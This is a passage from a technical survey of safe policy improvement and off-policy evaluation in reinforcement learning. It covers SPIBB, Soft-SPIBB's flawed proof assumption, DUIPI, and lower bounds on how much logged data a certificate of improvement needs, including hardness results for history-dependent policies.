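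A better policy may therefore exist even when the test returns "no solution found", and a team that gets this answer may want to know whether to collect more data. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, estimate how much the best policy in a given class improves on the baseline. Their method repeatedly learns a policy from all the observations so far and evaluates it on the next one, instead of splitting the data once. Nearly every observation is used for both learning and testing, but never to test a policy that it helped to choose. If even the upper confidence bound on the gain is below the cost of introducing a new policy, the team can stop. The intervals rely on a normal approximation for long logs. In data from a job-assistance experiment in Jordan, the method gave more cautious estimates than the original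 analysis but confirmed that matching the type of help to the person improved employment among Syrian refugees.

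## Changing the baseline only where the logs are rich

The safety test accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. A policy that is clearly better in common situations can therefore fail because it might be worse in rare ones, leaving the baseline in place everywhere. Another way to get a guarantee is to limit changes during learning, so that the new policy departs from the baseline only where the log holds enough evidence and follows the baseline everywhere else.

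Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, worked out an early version. The analyst fits a model of the environment to the log and forms the set $\Xi$ of all models that the log doesn't rule out. Where the log has many visits to a state and action, the models in $\Xi$ nearly agree about what follows, and where it has few they differ widely. The method then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline:

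$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M \in \Xi}\ \big(J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_b)\big),$$

where $J_M$ is the value in model $M$. Keeping the baseline gains exactly zero in every model, so the best guaranteed gain can't be negative, and the chosen policy is safe if $\Xi$ contains the true environment. A cruder test would compare the new policy's value in its worst model with the baseline's value in its best, and even the baseline could fail that test against itself.

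The best policy may have to randomise. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible models. One action gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing evenly between them guarantees an expected gain of 0.5. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it exactly. Their practical algorithm assumes that the analyst knows exactly what follows the baseline's own actions. If the baseline takes every action some of the time, that assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the algorithm treats the fitted model as correct.

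### Counting visits

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, made that last objection and replaced the hard optimisation with a simple rule. Their method, SPIBB, works on tasks with a limited number of states and actions and needs the baseline's action probabilities:

1. Count how often each state-action pair (a particular action in a particular state) occurs in the log. Call a pair uncertain if it occurs at most $N$ times.
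2. Fit a model of the environment from the counts.
3. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as the baseline does. Give all the remaining probability to the well-visited action with the highest estimated value.
4. Recompute the values under the resulting policy and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose that in some state the baseline chose among three drugs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the log shows 700, 200 and 100 uses. With $N = 150$, the third drug is uncertain and keeps its probability of 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to whichever of the first two drugs looks better.

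If only one action in a state has enough visits, step 3 gives that action the same probability it had under the baseline. SPIBB can therefore change the policy only in states where the baseline often took at least two different actions, and a nearly deterministic baseline has almost no such states.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take an uncertain action less often than the baseline, but never more often. In the example, it could drop the third drug altogether. Their proof doesn't cover this variant, because there is as little evidence for dropping the drug as for using it more. The variant still did better in most of their experiments. A reasonable baseline tends to take its better actions more often, so its rare actions are usually worse than average. When they collected the logs with a random policy instead, the original version did slightly better.

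### What the guarantee costs

For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\; -\; \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

The last bracket is the new policy's improvement in the fitted model. If it exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem certifies a gain in the real environment.

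The first term allows for errors in the model. It scales with $V_{\max}$, the largest absolute value that any policy can have. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which an error in the predicted transitions can affect the estimated value, or 20 steps when $\gamma = 0.95$. The term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

Inside the logarithm, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, which appear because the model has to be accurate for every state-action pair at once. The factor $2^{|S|}$ is the number of possible sets of next states, and it appears because the proof limits the error in the probability of each set. Its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states and soon dominates the other terms.

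$V_{\max}$ can also grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, in which case doubling the effective horizon multiplies the required visits by 16. This growth is steep, but far slower than the exponential growth that affects importance weights. SPIBB avoids exponential growth by relying on the recorded state, as fitted Q-evaluation does, so both can give wrong estimates when the record omits something that affects the outcome.

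The bound also has a point below which it guarantees nothing. The values of two policies can't differ by more than $2V_{\max}$, so a margin that large is empty. For the first term to fall below it, $N$ must exceed

$$\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

With 25 states, 5 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 83,000 visits to a pair. Laroche and colleagues mostly used an $N$ between 5 and 20 in their experiments.

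### Penalising uncertain values instead

Other methods let the policy change anywhere but mark down actions for which there is little evidence. The reward-adjusted MDP does this by subtracting a penalty from each estimated reward:

$$\tilde R(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits and the user chooses $\kappa$. DUIPI, a method by Schneegass and colleagues, estimates the uncertainty of each value more carefully. It carries the variance of the estimated rewards and transition probabilities through the calculation of $\hat Q$ and ranks actions by

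$$Q_u(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \xi\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat Q(s,a)\big)}.$$

If the values were normally distributed, $\xi = 2.33$ would make $Q_u$ a 99% lower bound. The variance calculation uses a linear approximation and ignores correlations between pairs, so DUIPI's guarantee is only approximate. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found that DUIPI sometimes chose actions that the log didn't contain. When they blocked such actions, its results improved greatly.

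Penalties can make an agent too cautious in a common situation described by Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, where an action leads to any of a large number of good states. The log may contain the action often enough to show that it works well, but each of the later states is rare and is penalized separately. Those penalties lower the action's estimated value enough to make it look bad.

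Laroche and colleagues compared the two approaches on a five-by-five grid where moves sometimes take the agent in the wrong direction. The baseline had an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs for each setting and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%. Simply trusting the fitted model improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced a disastrous policy, even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log contained them only once or twice, and a lucky outcome could make them look excellent.

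With $\kappa = 0.003$, the reward-adjusted method was among the best on average, but even then it had catastrophic runs on small logs. At 0.002 or less, it behaved like the method with no penalty, and at 0.004 or more, it tended to stay in the well-visited middle of the grid and ignore the goal. The worst runs of the SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline with $N = 5$, while those of the original version were slightly worse.

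Laroche and colleagues then tested the methods on the Random MDPs benchmark, which uses randomly generated environments with 50 states and 4 actions. When the baseline was poor, trusting the model worked best and was safe, while SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. When the baseline was already 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. They used $N = 10$, for which the first term of the bound is about 236 at $\delta = 0.05$. No policy in these environments can be worth more than 1, so the guarantee does not explain this success. The comparison with High Confidence Policy Improvement has a similar weakness, because they ran that method with $\delta = 0.9$, the setting that performed best.

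For tasks with continuous states, SPIBB replaces the counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contains, and the table of values with a neural network. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 logged transitions, the ordinary network performed worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with any $N$ of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of 300 runs when $N$ was at least 8. The theorem doesn't extend to these approximate counts.

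### The error in the Soft-SPIBB proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. A pair with $N$ visits allows no change, while one more visit allows a complete change. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget $\epsilon$ for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

The error $e(s,a)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, so changing the probability of an action with 100 visits uses twice as much of the budget as the same change to an action with 400. "Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping" reports that its method, Soft-SPIBB, did better than SPIBB in experiments, both on average and in the worst runs, and describes the method as provably safe.

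The proof has to stop errors from building up over a long task, and for this it relies on an assumption. If $(s',a')$ is the pair that follows $(s,a)$ under the baseline, the proof requires a constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$ such that for every pair

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a') \mid s,a\big] \le \kappa\, e(s,a).$$

The uncertainty must shrink from one step to the next, or grow only slightly. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it can grow by at most about 5% per step on average.

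Scholl and colleagues found a simple environment that violates this assumption. Its starting state has a single action, which leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. If the log contains 1,000 visits to the start and there are four end states, each end state has about 250 visits. Its uncertainty is about twice that of the start, because uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. With $n$ end states, the average uncertainty is at least $\sqrt n$ times that of the start, and it is larger if the visits are split unevenly. The assumption therefore fails whenever $\sqrt n > 1/\gamma$. Two end states are enough for any $\gamma$ above about 0.71, and a smaller $\gamma$ requires more. A longer log doesn't help, because it leaves the ratio between the counts unchanged.

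The counterexample refutes the proof's assumption, which removes the reason to believe that Soft-SPIBB is always safe. It doesn't show Soft-SPIBB choosing a harmful policy, because with only one action available, every policy is the same as the baseline. The assumption can also fail outside contrived cases, since it is normal for an action to have several possible next states. Scholl and colleagues checked the Random MDPs benchmark and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for every pair.

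Nadjahi and colleagues had a second theorem that doesn't need the assumption, and the repair builds on it. It adds a condition to the budget: in every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline according to the returns in the log,

$$\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) \ \ge\ \sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi_b(a \mid s).$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average return that followed the pair $(s,a)$ while the baseline was in charge. The gain from switching policies is a sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of the change in action probabilities times the true $Q$ of the baseline. Scholl and colleagues split this $Q$ into the estimate and its error. The new condition makes the part with the estimate nonnegative. The budget limits the part with the error to $\epsilon G_{\max}$ per step, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return. Adding up the discounted steps gives, with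 probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \frac{\epsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof requires the returns for each pair to be independent. The analyst can't assume they are, because returns that start a few steps apart in one long log share most of their rewards. The result also only limits the loss, and it doesn't guarantee a gain however long the log is.

### The Wet Chicken tests

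Scholl and colleagues tested these methods on Wet Chicken, a simulated boat trip towards a waterfall. The river has 25 positions and the boater has five actions. The reward rises as the boat nears the edge, but a boat that goes over has to start again. The current and turbulence vary across the river, so the boat's movement is much less predictable in some positions than in others. The best policy scores 43.1 and random paddling scores 20.7. The baseline usually steers to the middle of the river and stays there.

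The first round of tests ran each method, tuned for performance, 10,000 times on Wet Chicken and on Random MDPs. Methods that penalise uncertain values generally did best on average, especially with long logs. In the worst 1% of runs, methods that restrict the policy did better, although DUIPI overtook them on Random MDPs when the logs were long. DUIPI did poorly on Wet Chicken. The best method that restricts the policy was a Soft-SPIBB variant that penalises only taking uncertain actions more often, and it has no supporting proof. The repaired method did slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB.

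The tuned settings give no useful guarantee. For SPIBB, the chosen $N$ was 7 on Wet Chicken and 10 on Random MDPs. For the repaired method, the chosen setting was $\delta = 1$, which guarantees safety only with probability at least zero. These tests are evidence that restricting the policy works in small simulated tasks when the user can tune the settings on those tasks. A team with a single log and no simulator cannot choose $N$ this way.

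In the second round, Scholl and colleagues chose settings that would make the guarantees meaningful, allowing a loss of at most 8. For SPIBB, they report that this requires $N = 1{,}832{,}114$ at $\delta = 0.05$. That figure appears to contain a slip. Their formula for $N$ leaves $V_{\max}$ unsquared, whereas solving the bound for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta} = \frac{32 \times 20^2}{8^2 \times 0.05^2} \times 25.85 \approx 2.07 \text{ million}.$$

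The printed number matches the squared formula with $\delta = 0.95$, perhaps because someone entered the confidence level instead of the error rate. Correcting it strengthens the paper's conclusion that SPIBB is unusable here. The baseline in this round acted at random 20% of the time, so it took each of its less favoured actions in 4% of visits to a state. The boat would have to pass through a state about 52 million times before one of those actions reached 2.07 million visits, and until then SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged.

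They therefore left SPIBB out and compared the repaired method with DUIPI. The baseline had a value of 29.5, so the repaired method guaranteed at least 21.5. They ran the repaired method with an error term from Hoeffding's inequality and with one from the empirical Bernstein bound. The table gives the average value in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

| Steps in the log | Repaired method, Hoeffding | Repaired method, empirical Bernstein | DUIPI | DUIPI's own lower bound |
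|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With 10,000 steps, no method did noticeably better than the baseline. With a million steps, an average of 8,000 for each of the 125 pairs, the Hoeffding version achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement and the empirical Bernstein version a little over two fifths. The guaranteed 21.5 is barely better than acting at random, and raising the guarantee to 25.5 reduced the Hoeffding version's result at a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9.

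DUIPI looks much better from 500,000 steps on, and its lower bound is high enough to certify an improvement. That bound, like the others, held in every run. But the bound depends on DUIPI's approximations and may not hold elsewhere, so DUIPI is at best semi-safe in the terms used earlier.

### Tighter bounds and larger problems

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed the costly factor $2^{|S|}$ without changing the algorithm. Their proof treats each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions: did the environment move to the first possible state, and if not, to the second, and so on? Each question has only two answers, so its probability is easier to estimate than a whole distribution. The logarithm becomes

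$$\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta},$$

which grows very slowly with the number of states. For Wet Chicken, this cuts the requirement from 2.07 million visits per pair to about 1.18 million. With 100 states, 4 actions, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and both the margin and $\delta$ at 0.1, it falls from about 100 million to 21 million. A further refinement uses the exact distribution for two-way outcomes, but Wienhöft and colleagues say that even this case still needs over 10 million. In their own experiments they set $N$ by hand, as others had.

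An analyst who knows something about the environment's structure can pool data. If a robot slips with the same probability everywhere on a frozen lake, every move helps to estimate that probability. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, combine the visit counts of all state-action pairs that share the same probabilities. They also discard actions whose best possible result is worse than what the agent can guarantee. Each technique reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100 in some tasks and had no effect in others.

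Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one wrong estimate affects many pairs. In three of the five tasks that Engelen and colleagues tested, some runs ended below the baseline, and the drops were larger than with ordinary SPIBB. They point out that every drop was within the permitted loss, but with $N = 200$ the permitted loss in a simulated taxi task was about 2,895, far more than the largest possible performance gap between two policies in that task. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still wrote that a full guarantee needs substantial data for each pair, and they presented SPIBB as the practical alternative.

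Sharma and colleagues make the bound depend on the part of the environment that the baseline visits often. Their method recommends a change only if the action has at least $N$ visits and its average return is at least as good as the baseline's in that state. Everywhere else it defers to the current decision-maker. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{C(N)}{\delta}},$$

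where $C(N)$ is the number of pairs with at least $N$ visits. In Wet Chicken, where returns lie between 0 and 80, a margin of 8 at $\delta = 0.05$ would take about 310,000 visits if all 125 pairs qualified, and about 210,000 if only ten did. Most of the saving over SPIBB comes from using average returns, which removes $2^{|S|}$, and less from counting fewer pairs.

The method of Sharma and colleagues also doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities for learning, which suits records of doctors' decisions. In a grid task, SPIBB's worst runs became clearly worse when it had to estimate those probabilities. On intensive care records with $N = 50$, Sharma and colleagues' method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, which leaves a short list of changes that a clinician could review. Its version for continuous states compares actions as if the baseline would make all later decisions,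 so it can miss improvements that require several coordinated changes.

For large state spaces, Engelen and colleagues cite a 2023 version of SPIBB that searches ahead from the current state instead of solving the whole model, and a 2024 version for several cooperating agents. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks by keeping each update within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy. Its algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, a standard method, on 57 Atari games. But the algorithm collects new experience after each update, so a team with only historical logs can't use it.

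## How much logged data a guarantee needs, and when none is enough

SPIBB's proof requires millions of visits to each state-action pair, and Hoeffding's bound needs 18,500 episodes where betting needs 3,800. These figures are specific to the methods, so a better method might need less data. A lower bound proves that no method can give a valid guarantee with less than a certain amount of data, and for some logs no amount is enough.

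### Actions the baseline never takes

Suppose the two-action task has a third action that the baseline never takes. The log looks the same whether that action always succeeds or always fails, and a sound rule has to limit its errors in both cases.

Wang derives an exact condition from this. The analyst knows the baseline's action probabilities, knows that returns lie between 0 and some maximum, and assumes nothing else about the environment. Let $J_0(\pi_e)$ be the new policy's value when every unlogged action earns the worst possible reward, which is 0. A sound rule can certify an improvement if and only if

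$$J_0(\pi_e) > J(\pi_b).$$

We can show this by comparing an environment where the condition fails with a second one that differs only in giving a reward of 0 to every unlogged action. The new policy does not improve on the baseline in the second environment, so a sound rule accepts it there with probability at most $\delta$. Any given log is equally likely in both environments, so the rule also accepts the policy with probability at most $\delta$ in the first, however long the log and however good the policy.

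In the example, the baseline is worth 0.51. Suppose the new policy takes the alternative 80% of the time and the third action, which is not in the logs, 20% of the time. The alternative contributes $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, which is less than the baseline's value. If the third action always succeeds, the new policy is worth 0.68, but no amount of logged data can guarantee that it beats the baseline. A guarantee is possible only if the policy takes the third action less than 15% of the time and the alternative otherwise.

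Ordinary importance sampling also gives missing actions a return of zero. Wang's condition shows that no sound method can do better without further assumptions. To see how often the condition fails, Wang generated 40 random tasks with unlogged actions. In 26 of them no certificate was possible, and in 18 of those 26 the new policy was better than the baseline. Random tasks are weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals or shops, but they show that the condition fails in more than a few contrived cases.

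In long tasks, an unlogged action also leaves everything after it unknown. Suppose the only reward comes at the end and the new policy has a 1% chance at each step of taking an unlogged action. Over 100 steps, it avoids such actions in only 37% of episodes, and the other 63% have to count as total failures in the certificate.

A deterministic baseline, which always takes the same action in the same situation, is the extreme case. It takes each logged action with probability 1, so the new policy can't be more likely to take it, and no importance weight exceeds 1. The logged part of the new policy's behaviour therefore earns at most what the baseline earns, so without further assumptions nobody can certify any improvement on the baseline, even from changing a single decision. This matters because software often follows fixed rules, such as always showing the top-ranked item.

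Outside knowledge can raise the worst case. If earlier trials have established that the third action succeeds at least 30% of the time, the new policy above is worth at least $0.48 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, and a long enough log can certify the policy. If the baseline is deterministic, the log can show only how much the baseline earns, so all the evidence for the new action has to come from elsewhere.

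### The certification exponent

If the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, a long enough log can certify any real improvement. The amount of data needed depends on how closely the log resembles one from an environment where the new policy is no better than the baseline.

Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the baseline produces episode $\tau$ in the true environment. Let $\mathcal Q_0$ be the set of all distributions $q$ over episodes that the same baseline could produce in some environment where the new policy is no improvement. The environment can vary freely within this set, but the baseline's action probabilities can't. Wang's certification exponent is the distance from $P$ to the nearest member:

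$$K^* = \min_{q \in \mathcal Q_0} \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average evidence per episode against $q$ when $P$ is true. The main theorem states that any sound rule which examines episodes one at a time needs, on average, at least

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K^*}$$

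episodes to certify the new policy.

In the one-decision example, the new policy is no improvement whenever the alternative succeeds no more often than the usual action. The most confusing environment gives both actions a success rate of 0.51. The 90% of episodes with the usual action provide almost no evidence against it, because 0.50 and 0.51 are so close. The other 10% provide most of it:

$$K^* = 0.9 \times 0.00020 + 0.1 \times 0.01634 \approx 0.00181.$$

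At $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum is therefore $2.996/0.00181 \approx 1{,}650$ episodes on average. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 raises it to about 3,800.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $N$ be the number of episodes when the rule stops and certifies, and let $L_N$ be the sum of $\ln P(\tau_i)/q(\tau_i)$ over those episodes. If the rule is certain to stop eventually in the true environment, its chance of ever stopping in the environment behind $q$ satisfies

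$$\Pr\nolimits_q(\text{stop}) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-L_N}\big] \ \ge\ e^{-\mathbb{E}_P[L_N]} \ =\ e^{-\mathbb{E}_P[N]\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|q)}.$$

The first step rewrites a probability under $q$ as an average under $P$. The second is Jensen's inequality, and the third uses the fact that average evidence grows by $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)$ per episode. Stopping under $q$ is an error, so for a sound rule the left side is at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and choosing the nearest $q$ gives the theorem. A rule that might never stop needs infinitely many episodes on average, so the bound holds for it automatically.

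The argument also applies to rules that aren't sound. Any rule that certifies with less data than the bound requires will wrongly certify with probability above $\delta$ in the most confusing environment.

### The best possible bet

In the betting game described earlier, $K^*$ is also the fastest rate at which any gambler's log wealth can grow on average, provided the game never favours the gambler when the new policy is no better than the baseline. Under that condition, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false certificate, as before.

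The obvious bet is on the paired difference $X = (w-1)G$, which has a positive average only if the new policy is better. In the example, $X$ is 9 when the alternative succeeds, −1 when the usual action succeeds, and 0 after a failure. With the best constant stake on $X$ alone, about 0.020, wealth takes about 3,570 episodes to reach 20.

A gambler who knows the baseline's probabilities can also bet on which action the log will show next. Such side bets earn nothing on average in any environment. Their use is to offset losses on the main bet, which allows a larger stake. The best combination here doubles the stake on $X$ to about 0.040 and adds a side bet that loses 18.4% of wealth when the alternative appears and gains 2.0% when the usual action does:

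| Logged episode | Bet on $X$ alone | With the side bet |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative succeeds | +17.6% | +17.6% |
| Alternative fails | 0 | −18.4% |
| Usual action succeeds | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Usual action fails | 0 | +2.0% |

The combined bet gains when the usual action fails, which the simple bet ignores, and takes failures of the alternative into account. It grows at rate $K^*$, which shortens the wait from 3,570 episodes to about 1,650.

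This explains why a better estimator can't change $K^*$. Per-decision weighting and doubly robust corrections are side bets: each adds a term to $X$ whose average is zero in every environment, because it depends only on the baseline's known randomness. $K^*$ already accounts for the best side bet, so a good value function can bring a certificate closer to the limit but can't change the limit. Rules that reduce each episode to one number before testing can do no better than $K^*$, and often do worse because the reduction discards information. To lower the requirement, the analyst needs different data or stronger assumptions.

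The exponent can also be used to check the normal approximation. When the improvement is small, $K^*$ is close to the squared improvement divided by twice the variance of the best doubly robust estimate. In the example, that formula gives 0.00187, within 3% of the exact value. Over 189 random tasks, the median ratio of the exact exponent to the approximation was 1.03, but the ratios ranged from 0.014 to 19.4. The ratio was below 1 in 47% of the tasks. In those tasks, a test that relied on the approximation at very small $\delta$ would appear to need less data than any sound method does.

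### How far existing certificates fall short

Wang built a certifier that estimates the environment from the episodes so far, computes the best combined bet for that estimate, and updates it as data arrive. The average amount of data it needs approaches the lower bound as $\delta$ shrinks. Wang compared it with older methods at $\delta = 0.001$, running each method 100 times on each task.

In the memory tasks, the agent sees a cue in 10% of episodes, makes up to three choices that have no effect, and then picks a safe or a risky option. The risky option gives a reward only if the cue appeared, and the new policy picks it in exactly those episodes. The table lists the median numbers of episodes next to the lower bound on the average.

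| Task | Lower bound | Wang's certifier | Bet on $X$ alone | Empirical Bernstein | Truncated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no delay | 25 | 31 | 52 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Memory, one-step delay | 60 | 76 | 182 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Memory, two-step delay | 151 | 200 | 442 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Random task | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | 32,768 | 65,536 |

Across these tasks and some variants, the empirical Bernstein bound, the truncated bound and a third older method needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes as Wang's certifier, or failed to certify at all. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because Wang checked the older bounds only at sample sizes that double each time and divided $\delta$ among the checks, which can roughly double the number of episodes they need. The set-up doesn't explain most of the gap, though, and the error rates suggest that the older bounds needed more data because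 they were stricter than necessary. In the most confusing environments, with a permitted error rate of 5%, the three older bounds never accepted a policy wrongly, while Wang's certifier did so in 2.5% of runs.

Wang's certifier has a much smaller advantage over other betting methods, which are the fairer comparison. The best of them needed 1.05 to 2.65 times as many episodes as Wang's certifier on the memory tasks. On 24 random tasks, the ratio ranged from 0.93 to 3.82, with a median of 1.89. In Tiger, a standard puzzle in which the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one, the ratio was 2.8 to 4.1. Wang's certifier stayed within 1.64 times the lower bound on all these tasks, so a future method has little to gain on them.

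These tasks are small because the exact certifier has to go through every possible episode, which is practical only when there are at most a few thousand. Wang also gives a version for larger tasks that takes less computation and needs only a limit on how far the two policies' probabilities can differ at each step. In a task with an improvement of 0.05, this version needed a median of 2,462 episodes to reach a certificate when five irrelevant steps separated the cue from the decision, and 8,045 when there were 40 such steps. With an improvement of 0.02 and 40 steps, only 60% of runs reached a certificate within 65,536 episodes.

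### Why long tasks can need exponentially many episodes

Importance weights can grow exponentially with the horizon, but so far that has been a fact about one family of estimators. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed sample-size results and found that nearly all fit one pattern:

$$N \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{poly}(H) \times \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

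where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, complexity measures how much there is to learn about the environment, and $\text{poly}(H)$ is a power of the horizon such as $H^3$. The coverage factor grows as coverage worsens, and it can hide an exponential.

Wang's exponent shows how. Let $A$ be the event that the new policy could have taken every action in a logged episode, and let $r_A$ be the part of the baseline's value that comes from such episodes. If the only reward comes at the end and could always be zero, and $J(\pi_b) > r_A$, then

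$$K^* \le \Pr(A)\,\ln\frac{J(\pi_e) - r_A}{J(\pi_b) - r_A}.$$

The improvement could vanish in an environment where rewards are lower only in matching episodes, those whose logged actions are all ones the new policy could take. Only matching episodes can therefore provide evidence against such an environment. Suppose the new policy permits one action at each of $d$ steps, while the baseline picks evenly between two. The probability that an episode matches is then at most $2^{-d}$. If the new policy is worth 0.6 and the baseline 0.4, certifying the improvement at $\delta = 0.05$ takes at least 7,500 episodes on average when $d = 10$, and about 7.7 million when $d = 20$. These minimums apply to every sound method that makes no further assumption about the environment.

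An assumption can remove the exponential growth in the data requirement, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. In the memory tasks, the choices between the cue and the final decision have no effect. An analyst who assumes this can ignore them, which multiplies the exponent by 2.4, 6.0 and 13.4 for delays of one, two and three steps and makes the requirement the same at every delay. But when Wang ran the certifier that uses this assumption in an environment that violated it, in every run it certified a policy that was no improvement. Fitted Q-evaluation and SPIBB similarly reduce the data they need by treating the recorded state as complete, which carries a similar risk.

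### Policies with memory and hidden states

Logs often don't record the complete state. This case can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state is hidden and the agent sees only observations that depend on it. A good policy may then need to use earlier observations and actions, as a doctor choosing a dose considers how the patient responded to the last one.

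Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, proved that a broad class of methods fails on history-dependent policies. Their example has two actions, left and right, and the episode's reward is 1 if the agent goes left at the next-to-last step and 0 otherwise. If the agent has only gone left so far, both new policies go left again, except at the next-to-last step, where one goes left and gets 1 while the other goes right and gets 0. After any history that contains a right turn, the two policies behave identically.

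The baseline picks actions at random, so with 20 steps, fewer than one logged episode in 250,000 contains the history on which the policies differ. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation use the new policy's choices only on logged histories, so they would almost always treat the two policies as identical. The number of episodes they need doubles with each extra step.

The environment in this example is completely known, so anyone could find both values by simulating the policies in it. The difficulty comes from how these methods use the new policy, and a method that fits a model and runs the policy on histories generated by that model avoids it. Zhang and Jiang prove that fitting the most likely hidden-state model gives an error that grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the candidate models include the true one and the log covers the hidden states well. Their result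 also requires either that each observation gives real information about the current hidden state, or that the observations and actions that follow do so and the baseline has no memory.

Zhang and Jiang show that even this guarantee can fail if the only candidate that produces the same observations as the true environment does so from a larger set of hidden states. A rival candidate can then match every logged episode except one very rare sequence.

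They left open the case where the baseline has memory and only the later part of the episode reveals the hidden state, and conjectured that it was intractable. Two papers have since proved the conjecture. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, describes a corridor with two lanes that look the same to the agent. At each step the agent can keep its lane, switch to lane 0 or switch to lane 1. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The two candidate environments differ only in which lane the agent ends up in if its first action is to keep its lane. The new policy always keeps its lane, so it is worth 1/4 in one environment and 3/4 in the other.

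The baseline takes every action at least a sixth of the time, and it visits each lane in at least a third of episodes. By the usual measures, coverage is good. But a single switch erases the effect of the first step, so only episodes with no switch carry any information about the new policy. Their share is

$$p_H = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{H-2}.$$

The number of episodes needed therefore grows like $(3/2)^H$, even for an analyst who knows both candidates completely. The best possible estimator discards every episode with a switch and checks whether successes outnumber failures in the rest. To be right 90% of the time, it needs 43 episodes at $H = 4$, 1,110 at $H = 12$ and 143,982 at $H = 24$. Each of those logs contains about six informative episodes on average.

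Coverage looks good because the baseline has memory. After switching to a lane, the baseline tends to repeat the same switch, so its later actions reveal the current lane and satisfy the condition that the future reveals the hidden state. But they don't reveal what happened at the first step once a switch has erased that information. Jajoo also tried two ways of supplying the missing information. Seven new episodes from the new policy were enough for 90% success at any horizon, as were four from the baseline if the log also showed the lane after the first step.

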